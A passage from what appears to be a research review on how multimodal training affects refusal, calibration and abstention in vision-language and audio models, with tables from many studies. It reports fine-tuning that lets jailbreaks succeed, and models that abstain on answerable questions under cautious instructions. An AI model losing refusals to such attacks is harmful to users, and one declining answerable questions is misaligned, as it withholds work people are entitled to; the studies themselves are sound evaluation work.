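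The damage may depend on which layers change. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent. Jailbreaks then succeeded 99.8% of the time. Freezing the bottom three layers during this training reduced the rate to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.2%. Vectors from a connector enter the backbone through those same layers, so repeating the experiment on a vision-language model would show whether it could learn to use images and keep its refusals with those layers frozen.

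*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision-language models with their language-model backbones, using a white image to stand in for text-only input. All three gave more harmful answers than their backbones. But a blank image alone makes LLaVA-1.5-7B much more likely to help with harmful requests, so this design can't separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of the image.

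### The same training questions, spoken and typed

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned speech models on harmless spoken questions with answers, then tested them on harmful requests in synthesized speech. They froze the encoder and trained small matrices (LoRA) in the backbone. They also trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions, which kept the words but changed the form from audio to text. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on AdvBench after training on the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests.

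| Model | Before | After typed training | After spoken training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

The results for Audio Flamingo 3 count against the common-damage explanation. Training on typed questions made the model safer, while training on the same questions in spoken form, for the same number of steps, made it less safe, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Omni fits the explanation better, because typed and spoken training both weakened its refusals. In Kimi-Audio, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after spoken training on the closest quarter of the data, but only to 5.4% after training on a random quarter.

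Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing. They argue this partly on the grounds that the encoder was frozen, so its output could not have changed. That argument is weak because detecting harm also depends on the backbone, whose weights did change. They also found that the refusal signal collapsed in the later layers, but for Qwen2.5-Omni they computed the refusal direction from 519 refused requests and only one answered request.

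A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought harmful answers on AdvBench back to nearly zero, which is stronger evidence that the models could still recognize harm. But a model that refused everything would also have given almost no harmful answers. Since all the test requests were spoken, the experiment doesn't show whether the models' refusals of typed requests had changed.

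### Confidence without a picture

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the closest calibration counterpart to the refusal comparison in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its backbone, Vicuna, the same typed multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They also compared two Qwen models and tried several repairs on LLaVA.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
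|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 53.9% | 0.201 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.8% | 0.420 |
| LLaVA with a computer-generated picture | 40.1% | 0.395 |
| LLaVA with rescaled confidence | 39.8% | 0.095 |
| LLaVA with imagined image vectors | 62.2% | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.4% | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0% | 0.078 |

LLaVA was less accurate than Vicuna and more confident. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence was their accuracy plus their calibration error, or about 74% for Vicuna and 82% for LLaVA. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in calibration error therefore came from lower accuracy, and the rest from higher confidence.

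The Qwen pair shows a much smaller loss of calibration, and training on images may not be the cause. Kim and colleagues compared a base language model with a vision-language model that had also learned to follow instructions, and post-training tends to make models overconfident even when it uses only text. So the large loss is established for LLaVA, a 2023 design, but not for vision-language models in general.

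Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the missing image. In a separate test on questions about photographs, they replaced each photograph with a detailed description. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and its calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.254. When an image generator drew a new picture from the description, accuracy rose to 84.4% and calibration error fell to 0.149. The new picture could hold no more information about the original photograph than the description did, so LLaVA evidently used that information better as a picture than as words, the opposite of what happens when it has to recall facts about a monument.

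The missing image and the changed weights are parts of the same explanation, however. LLaVA has trouble answering without a picture, while Vicuna doesn't, because LLaVA's backbone weights changed during training in which a picture was usually present.

The most successful repair was a small network that takes the question as input and produces vectors to replace the missing image. LLaVA's own weights stayed frozen, so visual training had not erased whatever the repair restored. But the network was trained on 2,000 questions with correct answers, drawn from the same families of tests, and with it LLaVA scored well above Vicuna. The repair must therefore have added some knowledge of the tests as well as restoring what was lost.

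Its results on unfamiliar tests raise a similar doubt. On two tests with two possible answers each, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 68.0% and from 34.0% to 66.0%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as it would if LLaVA had given nearly everything one label before the repair and the other label after it. Blank images and random vectors didn't reproduce the gains, so they depended on the network's output.

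Rescaling the confidence is a simpler repair. As with GPT-4o's raw scores, dividing LLaVA's scores by a single number removed most of the calibration error without changing any of its answers. Much of the problem was therefore that LLaVA's confidence was uniformly exaggerated. Calibration error alone doesn't show whether that confidence had also become a worse guide to which answers were right.

### A truthfulness score that went up

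An older result seems to contradict this. In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported that training on LLaVA's image data made language models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On one version of the test, a visually trained Llama 2 model scored 32.1%, compared with 29.5% for Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with more than a million human annotations.

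However, the model that scored 32.1% started from the base version of Llama 2, which had not been trained as an assistant. Of the models that had, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat did not improve on this version of the test, but the smaller OpenAlpaca-3B gained up to 2.2 points.

| Starting model | Before visual training | After full training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, base | 22.0% | 23.6% | not tested |
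| Vicuna, assistant | 32.0% | 23.8% | not tested |
| Llama 2, base | 25.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, assistant | 29.5% | 27.7% | 29.4% |

The Vicuna row is the most informative. Vicuna is LLaMA trained further as an assistant, and after visual training the two models had almost the same score on one version of TruthfulQA and were within 0.1 points of each other on the other two. Visual training seems to have removed the truthfulness that Vicuna gained from assistant training. Yet Vicuna's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 47.2% to 44.0%, far above the visually trained LLaMA's 27.7%. Vicuna kept most of its knowledge but became less likely to use it when answering, much as the third premise and the distinction between signals and rules would suggest. The small drop on MMLU also suggests that the 14-point loss in Kim and colleagues' test depends partly on the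 model version or on how they posed the questions.

When Tu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on the same conversations without the images, the models did nearly as well; including the images added an average of 2.5 points. Most of the effect came from the text of the training answers, as it did when training on Alpaca weakened refusal.

TruthfulQA measures truthfulness more than honesty because it compares answers with the facts, not with what the model has stored. It marks a model wrong for sincerely repeating a misconception it learned and gives it credit for a correct guess. The multiple-choice versions also score the probabilities of prewritten answers, so they don't show whether the model would have expressed doubt in its own words.

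With that limit in mind, truthfulness and refusal can be compared in two models trained from Llama 2 Chat with LoRA. Tu and colleagues' model kept its TruthfulQA score, while MiniGPT-v2 answered 19% of the AdvBench instructions that Llama 2 Chat had always refused. If the new training had generally overwritten the old, both truthfulness and refusal should have declined. This is some evidence that refusal can fail while truthfulness holds, but it is only suggestive because the two models learned from different data. Vicuna also lost both truthfulness and refusal, which fits general overwriting well.

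### One model, two forms of the same problem

Changed weights can't explain why the same model behaves differently on two inputs. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, gave ten models problems in two equivalent forms, such as a function shown as a graph or written as an equation, and asked them to state their confidence as a number. The table shows the calibration error for six of the models.

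| Model | Problem as a picture | Problem as text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Nine of the ten models were worse calibrated with pictures. They were also less accurate when solving problems from pictures, particularly in mathematics, so a model that kept stating the same confidence would show a gap like this. The third prediction describes this failure, in which a model doesn't allow for the unreliability of its own perception.

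The exception, o3, shows that the failure isn't inevitable. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use images within their reasoning, and both were generally better calibrated than the other models. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On a test of visual mathematics, o1 and o4-mini answered 51.0% and 52.4% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors of 0.447 and 0.327, while o3 answered 56.0% correctly, with an error of 0.111.

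A model's stated confidence can also omit available information about its reliability. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested ways of predicting errors in twelve open vision-language models. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Showing the model its own answer and measuring the probability that it would call the answer true gave 0.71, and comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers gave 0.74. These two methods drew useful information about errors from the models' behaviour that stated confidence mostly left out, which suggests the problem is at the output stage.

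### Uncertainty about sound

Speech and audio models show the same split between computed and reported confidence. In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026), the probability a model gave to the first token of its answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.740 across four open models and five multiple-choice tests. Asking the model whether the recording supported its answer gave only 0.596. Seifi and colleagues found that such self-judgment is unreliable in small vision-language models and improves with size, so the weak result may be due more to the audio models' modest size than to the use of sound.

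Grace and Wang then removed the recordings but kept the questions and answer options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points. The models became less certain, and the average disagreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.54 to 0.67. But the AUROC of the first-token probability fell by 0.108, so their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Removing the question instead lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points and the AUROC by 0.010, probably because options such as "a dog barking" make the question easy to guess.

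These models therefore detect a missing recording to some extent, which contradicts the strongest form of the third prediction. The experiment can't show whether they detect missing sound less well than missing text, because removing the question took away much less of the evidence than removing the recording did.

Some apparent failures to abstain in such tests may come from a bias against the last option. One of the five tests always lists abstaining last, as option E. After Grace and Wang moved the correct answers around, Audio Flamingo 3 got 54.5% right when the answer was one of the first four options and 19.7% when it was option E.

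### When text, video and sound disagree

A model may also receive conflicting evidence. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, started with matching sets of text, video and sound about one subject, such as a barking dog. They replaced one, two or all three with material about other subjects, then asked a factual question about the original subject, with four possible answers and an option to abstain. Human annotators judged when abstaining was right. The table shows results for the synthetic half of the test, without step-by-step reasoning.

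| Inputs replaced | Should abstain, according to annotators | Abstained, average of ten models | Gemini 2.5 correct | Gemini 2.5 average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| One | 0% | 10% | 91.0% | 99.3% |
| Two | 1.2% | 24% | 70.5% | 98.5% |
| All three | 97.6% | 52% | 60.0% | 96.9% |

As the conflict increased, the models abstained more often, but still not often enough when nothing about the original subject remained. Gemini 2.5's confidence hardly changed, even though it was right only 60% of the time when all three inputs were wrong. That figure includes correct abstentions, so its confidence can't be fully explained by the model being rightly confident that it should abstain.

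The models' extra caution when two inputs are replaced is harder to fault. The three inputs then usually show three different subjects, with nothing to indicate which is the original. The annotators could still choose an answer, presumably because the replacements rarely matched any of the options. When the researchers removed the options for two Qwen models, accuracy with two replaced inputs fell by more than 60 points. Abstaining when three sources contradict each other may be honest, even where the benchmark counts it as an error.

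Step-by-step reasoning brought abstention closer to the human standard in eight of the ten models, but it pushed measured confidence to 100% in two of them at every level of conflict. Those two may still have been uncertain. Once a model has written out reasoning that favours option B, it will almost certainly answer B, so the probability of that answer is a poor measure of how sure the model was beforehand.

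The models also relied on some inputs far more than others. When two inputs were replaced, they were right 79.6% of the time with the text left intact, 68.7% with the video and 36.4% with the sound. People could identify the subject about equally well from each. The text may have been richer in other ways, as Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't explain the gap between video and sound. General damage to the backbone can't explain it either, because the same weights handled every combination. The cause must be how well each encoder's output reaches the backbone, or how much the backbone has learned to rely on it.

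## Tests of refusal and honesty in the same model

The fifth prediction is that repairing a model's refusals does not repair its honesty, or the reverse. A direct test would train a vision-language model to refuse more harmful requests, then check whether it also abstains more often when a picture doesn't contain the answer. Researchers have not run this test, but in similar experiments they have given models separate instructions about evidence and about harm, trained and steered models to abstain, and scored many models on both refusal and honesty. In most of these experiments the two change separately, as predicted, but work on text models shows that changing one can also change the other.

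### Instructions about evidence and about harm

Suresh and colleagues gave three vision-language models 900 unanswerable but harmless questions from MoHoBench. They tested the instruction about evidence, the vaguer one that gave no ground for refusing, and another that asked the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. If a model treats harm and missing evidence as separate reasons to refuse, the instruction about harm should not change how often it declines these questions. The table shows how often the models declined when the instruction came before the question.

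| Model | No instruction | Evidence | Harm | No ground given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 27.1% | 55.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 32.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 56.2% |

The evidence instruction raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, whether it came before or after the question. The harm instruction changed them by −2 to +13 points, and in three of the six comparisons the change was within sampling error.

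The harm instruction had the largest effect on the smallest model, InternVL3-2B. Its refusals rose by 13 points, of which about 7 cited missing evidence, 4 gave no clear reason and only 1 cited harm. Telling this model to look out for harm mostly made it more likely to decline, and it then gave whatever reason suited the question. A model with a shared rule for declining should behave this way. The two larger models showed this pattern much less.

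The comparison isn't quite even, because only the harm instruction told the model to answer normally otherwise.

Many individual responses can also change while the total refusal rate barely moves. With the harm instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell by only 1.6 points, yet 21.8% of its responses changed category, for example from an answer to a refusal or from one stated reason to another. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusals by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and raised them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. A difference between two models' refusal rates can therefore depend on where researchers place the instruction.

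### A "safe and cautious" assistant

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) report in *When Safety Overrides Vision* that safety instructions make models abstain on questions they can answer. The instruction describes the model as "a safe and cautious vision-language assistant" and asks it to abstain when the image doesn't contain enough information, but it doesn't mention harm. The study is therefore about models being too cautious when judging whether they have enough evidence, and doesn't show safety refusals spreading to harmless questions.

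The instruction affected three models very differently. On three sets of 2,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained without the instruction and abstained on 28–56% of questions with it. Phi-3-Vision's abstention rate rose from 4–7% to 36–44%, while LLaVA-1.6 never abstained on more than 13%.

To find out whether the models had stopped using the picture, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the score of the first word of the response:

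$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

Here $z_l$ is the word's score at layer $l$. The picture still affected the score when the models abstained. But the first word of an abstention is often "Not", as in "Not visible", so this shows that the picture influenced the decision to abstain, not that the models still had the right answer.

Steering gives better evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a direction from the difference between abstentions and answers, then subtracted it while keeping the cautious instruction. VQA-v2 contains everyday questions about photographs, GQA contains questions about relations between objects, and POPE contains questions about whether an object is present.

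| Model and test | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34% → 39% | 44% → 33% | 22% → 28% |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33% → 45% | 40% → 30% | 27% → 25% |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55% → 85% | 36% → 10% | 9% → 5% |

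On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL got roughly four in five of the additional answers right, assuming that steering didn't change the answers it was already giving. It evidently could answer most of these questions but had been declining to. On POPE, only about half of the additional answers were right, no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so much of its abstention there may have been justified.

Some of these abstentions were actually answers, because Gupta and Chakraborty counted any response containing "not visible" as an abstention. For example, when asked whether an image showed a car, Qwen3-VL said "No" without the instruction and "Not visible" with it, and they counted the second response as an abstention.

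The models also differed internally. In Qwen3-VL, abstentions and answers separated along the steering direction from the middle layers onward. The separation was weaker in LLaVA-1.6, and in Phi-3-Vision the two groups largely overlapped. Steering worked best in the later layers of all three models, which fits the output-stage explanation, at least for abstention.

### Training and steering a model to abstain

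If improving honesty also improved safety, a model trained to abstain should refuse more harmful requests. Suresh and colleagues used several methods to train each of their three models to decline questions that a picture can't answer. Without an added instruction, supervised fine-tuning and a preference method called ORPO raised the refusal rate from 14–35% to 84–95%. With the evidence instruction, the rate reached 97–100%.

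Many of these refusals also included an attempt to answer. This mix appeared in up to a third of a model's responses. None of the trained models refused to describe a picture, so they had not learned to decline everything. But describing a picture is about the easiest request, so this check wouldn't reveal whether a model had become too cautious about harder questions. None of the trained models gave a safety refusal either, but this is not very informative because no question was harmful.

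Steering was weaker but more selective. Suresh and colleagues took each model's direction from answered to declined questions and added it under all seven combinations of instruction and position. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 points, and in most cases the new refusals mainly cited missing evidence. The models switched from an answer to a safety refusal on at most 1.1% of questions. Random directions of the same length had no comparable effect.

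The direction therefore doesn't make a model treat harmless questions as dangerous. It could still make the model refuse more dangerous requests, since different kinds of declining share some mechanisms in text models. Adding the direction while the model responds to harmful requests would test this, but the experiment didn't include any.

Hasanov and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.6 more narrowly. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the model abstained correctly and others that were active when it answered correctly. They then strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features, pushing harder when the abstention features were already active. The table compares this method with an instruction to abstain and with the best method for rejecting low-confidence answers. The first row is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable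 questions, which is low if either accuracy is low. The other rows show how often the model both answered a question and abstained on its unanswerable twin.

| Why the question was unanswerable | Unmodified | Instruction | Low confidence | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasons (UNK-VQA) | 35.2 | 11.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Right answer missing from the choices | 24.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 30.2% |
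| Choices don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |

On UNK-VQA, the instruction made the model abstain on 93.8% of unanswerable questions but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%. Steering raised abstention from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy to 31.5%. But on the paired questions, the plain instruction beat steering in two of the three cases.

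In a separate test on text, steering a small Qwen model raised its score on mathematical problems from 71.1 to 77.6 but slightly lowered its score on questions that require combining several facts, from 61.1 to 59.9. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal controls abstention. This complicates the fifth prediction, because if a repair for one kind of missing evidence doesn't transfer to another, its failure to transfer to safety wouldn't show that harm and knowledge are especially distinct.

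### Thirteen models, typed and pictured

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of refusal and honesty. It tested 16 models on requests that are dangerous only when the image and text are combined. It also asked for judgments that a picture can't support, such as which of two people should get a mortgage. A model should answer that appearance gives no evidence, so these questions measure a kind of abstention, although the model may also have learned to decline them during safety training against discrimination.

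For 13 of the models, Liu, Shi and colleagues repeated both tests in text, using Gemini to combine each picture and question into one sentence. A third test used questions about details that can't be determined from the picture, such as whether a sculpture is metal or wood. It had no text version because the questions make no sense without the picture. In the table, a negative change means the model did worse with the picture than with the text.

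| Model | Safety score, pictured | Safety, change from text | Declining to judge by appearance, change from text | Recognized unknowable details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | −0.2 | −13.3 | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | not tested | not tested | 38.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 62.2% | not tested | not tested | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.2% | −1.2 | −16.5 | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 58.9% | −7.5 | −34.3 | 12.0% |
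| Gemma 3 12B | 56.8% | −7.0 | −2.4 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning | 56.4% | −7.9 | −30.1 | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9% | −8.3 | −29.0 | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.6% | not tested | not tested | 12.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.8% | −8.7 | +4.6 | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.9% | −8.6 | +5.2 | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.4% | −9.3 | −13.2 | 20.8% |
| MiniCPM 4.5 | 44.9% | +4.7 | −4.0 | 28.5% |
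| InternVL3-8B | 43.0% | −11.6 | +12.4 | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.9% | −8.9 | −21.9 | 2.6% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | −13.8 | −16.5 | 8.4% |

Pictures lowered the safety score in 12 of the 13 models and made 10 of the 13 more willing to judge people by appearance. The correlation between the two losses, calculated from these figures, is almost exactly zero. With pictures, InternVL3-8B became less safe but also less willing to judge people by appearance, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept its safety score but became much more willing to do so. If the same damage caused both losses, models with a larger loss on one measure should usually have had a larger loss on the other.

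Thirteen models are too few to be confident of this, because a true correlation anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.55 could easily produce a result near zero, and several of the models are closely related. Liu, Shi and colleagues also report different scores for the same test in different places. Gemma 3 4B declined to judge by appearance 44.4% of the time in the comparison with text but 22.8% in the main results. Using the lower figure would turn its 5-point gain into a 16-point loss. Using the main results for every model still gives a low correlation, about 0.1.

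The sizes of the two losses can't be compared directly either. Liu, Shi and colleagues kept requests adapted from older collections only if the image versions had drawn an unsafe or doubtful response from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That selection made them more likely to find a loss of safety with pictures. Gemini's one-sentence versions may also have stated a danger that the image and question only implied.

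On the third test, safer models also tend to be more honest about which details a picture can't show, with a correlation of 0.50 across all 16 models. But both scores rise with accuracy on ordinary visual questions from the same collection (correlations of 0.64 and 0.84), and adjusting for that accuracy reduces the correlation between safety and honesty to −0.08. Better vision seems to help with both, which would make sense if both begin with recognizing what is in the picture.

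In Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning reduced refusals for pictures but not for text. Both the ordinary and reasoning versions declined to judge by appearance about 48% of the time in text. With pictures, the ordinary version declined 34.8% of the time and the reasoning version 13.6%. Liu, Shi and colleagues suggest that models respond as if a picture provided extra evidence when it doesn't.

### Requests that are only partly unacceptable

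A user might send a photograph of a locked bicycle and ask what colour it is and how to remove the lock without the owner noticing. A good response gives the colour and refuses to help remove the lock. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) introduces KoNA, a benchmark of such mixed requests, each paired with a simpler request that contains only the unacceptable part. The benchmark covers safety, false premises, details hidden from view, assumptions that no image could confirm, and tasks that a model can't perform.

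KoNA tested the same six models on every category, so it shows how one change affects both refusal and honesty. The table gives the share of appropriate responses, first to the simple request and then to the mixed one.

| Model | Harmful request | Hidden detail | Unconfirmable assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 20% → 2% | 27% → 22% | 18% → 12% |
| InternVL3-78B | 56% → 28% | 42% → 40% | 39% → 33% |
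| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43% → 1% | 32% → 27% | 19% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% → 21% | 80% → 50% | 52% → 48% |
| GPT-5 | 95% → 91% | 58% → 48% | 34% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% → 69% | 47% → 39% | 39% → 36% |

Some models did better on refusal and others on honesty. GPT-5 handled 95% of the harmful requests correctly but only 58% of the questions about hidden details, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B handled 60% and 80% correctly. In the four open models, adding an innocent question lowered the safety score by an average of 32 points, while the honesty scores fell by about 10 points for hidden details and 5 for unconfirmable assumptions.

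A model can score lower on a mixed request either by helping with the harmful part or by refusing the whole request, which leaves the innocent part unanswered. Kim, Jang and Kim observed both kinds of failure when they extended older benchmarks in the same way.

Asking the models to think step by step gives a clearer result because it can be judged on simple requests alone. It made five of the six models better at correcting false premises, with InternVL3-78B rising from 35% to 68%. But it improved no model's safety score by more than one point, and it cut the score from 43% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 20% to 3% in InternVL3-2B. This is the strongest support in any of these studies for the fifth prediction, because the intervention reduced one failure but left the other about the same or made it worse.

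Step-by-step reasoning helped little with questions about hidden details, however, and only GPT-5 became much better at rejecting assumptions that couldn't be confirmed. Correcting a false premise requires checking a visible detail against the question. Reasoning may have improved that check without improving models' ability to recognize when they lack information.

Kim, Jang and Kim also fine-tuned two small models on all five categories together. The models then handled 99 to 100% of the simple harmful requests and 82 to 88% of those about hidden details or unconfirmable assumptions. Because the training covered every category, it can't show whether training on one would have improved the others. It did show how easily training on refusals can affect answerable questions. When they left fully answerable examples out of the supervised fine-tuning, InternVL3-2B handled only 38% of answerable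 questions properly, down from 77% before any training. Including those examples and adding a round of reinforcement learning raised this to 70%.

The gains from safety fine-tuning didn't fully carry over to MM-SafetyBench, which uses a different set of harmful requests. On its simple requests, InternVL3-2B improved from 78% to 88% after fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 75% to 65%.

### When less hallucination means weaker refusal

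Text models provide the clearest evidence against the prediction. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) examines why reducing hallucination can also weaken refusals. The researchers looked for the attention heads that contribute most to each behaviour. For refusal, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, and they used a matching method for hallucination. The two sets of heads overlapped noticeably. LoRA fine-tuning intended to reduce hallucination lowered the activity of the refusal heads and left other heads mostly unchanged. When the researchers replaced the activity of the overlapping heads in the original model, attacks on its safety training succeeded more often.

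In this case, an intervention to improve truthfulness made the model less safe. Neither the common-damage explanation nor a shared rule for declining quite predicts this. The effect on safety may depend on the kind of intervention. Training a model to decline more often and training it to produce true answers both reduce hallucination, but the first pushes it toward refusals of every kind, whereas the second could teach it to answer more readily.

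Son and colleagues, who found a large common component in the directions for knowledge and safety refusals, also steered text models along each direction. Steering along either one generally made the models decline questions they would otherwise have answered, most strongly in Llama. The researchers then isolated the part of each direction that was specific to one kind of refusal. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge-specific part produced more refusals that cited a lack of knowledge, while the safety-specific part produced more that cited safety. This fits their view that a model selects refusal before it specifies the reason.

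If vision-language models inherit this arrangement, it would explain InternVL3-2B's response to the instruction about harm. The instruction would have made the model more likely to decline in general, while the harmless questions gave it a different reason for declining. The arrangement would also explain how Suresh and colleagues' steering could produce almost no safety refusals and still act partly on a shared mechanism. To tell a specific repair from a shared one, a study would have to measure how often models decline both harmful and unanswerable requests, and the reasons they give.

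### Comparing unequal losses

Even a study that measured all of this would face a difficulty with the scale. Suppose the signal for a set of requests varies normally with standard deviation $\sigma$ around an average of $\mu$, and the model declines when the signal is above $\tau$. (For abstention, the signal here is a sign that evidence is missing.) Its rate of declining is

$$P(\text{decline}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

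where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If harmful requests average 2 standard deviations above the threshold and unanswerable questions 0.5, the model declines 98% of the first and 69% of the second. Now let an encoder weaken both signals by exactly one standard deviation. Refusals fall to 84% and abstentions to 31%. The losses are 14 and 38 points, although the damage is the same.

Unequal difficulty, rather than a difference between the dispositions, may explain the gap in GPT-5's results on KoNA. Its safety score fell by 4 points on mixed requests and its score on hidden details by 10, but the falls are practically equal in standard deviations, at 0.30 and 0.25. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's safety score fell by more than 2 standard deviations and its score on hidden details by less than 0.2. Unequal difficulty can't explain that gap, though blanket refusals might explain part of it. Matching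 harmful and unanswerable requests so that a model declines both equally often in text would largely remove the problem, but none of these studies did this.

The judges are another source of uncertainty. Suresh and colleagues' judge, a Qwen model, classified all 854 refusals by their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B as citing missing evidence. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, their judge rated its reasons barely better than none. The training data may have differed, but the judges may also have used different standards for whether "I can't tell from this image" counts as a reason. Checks against human raters don't settle this. In *CSR-Bench*, people agreed with the judge on at least 96% of the responses they checked, but the judge's rubric for questions about appearance accepts any statement that the model can't or shouldn't answer, so a refusal that calls the question offensive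 gets the same score as one that cites missing evidence.

Results from one model may not hold for another. Direct preference optimization on the same data raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 88.7% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only to 31.1% in InternVL3-8B, although the two models started at fairly similar rates. Comparing a safety repair in one model with an honesty repair in another would therefore provide very little evidence about how safety and honesty differ.

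Suresh and colleagues already have the models for a direct test. Their versions of three models differ only in their training to abstain, and they could give every version harmful requests as text and as images. If the training changed a rule that honesty and refusal share, refusals of harmful requests should rise along with abstentions, but if it changed only the response to missing evidence, the refusal rate should stay the same. The reverse test would check whether the models that *MMAligner* repaired to refuse harmful pictures also abstain when a picture lacks the answer, for example when asked for the next bus time with the timetable out of frame.
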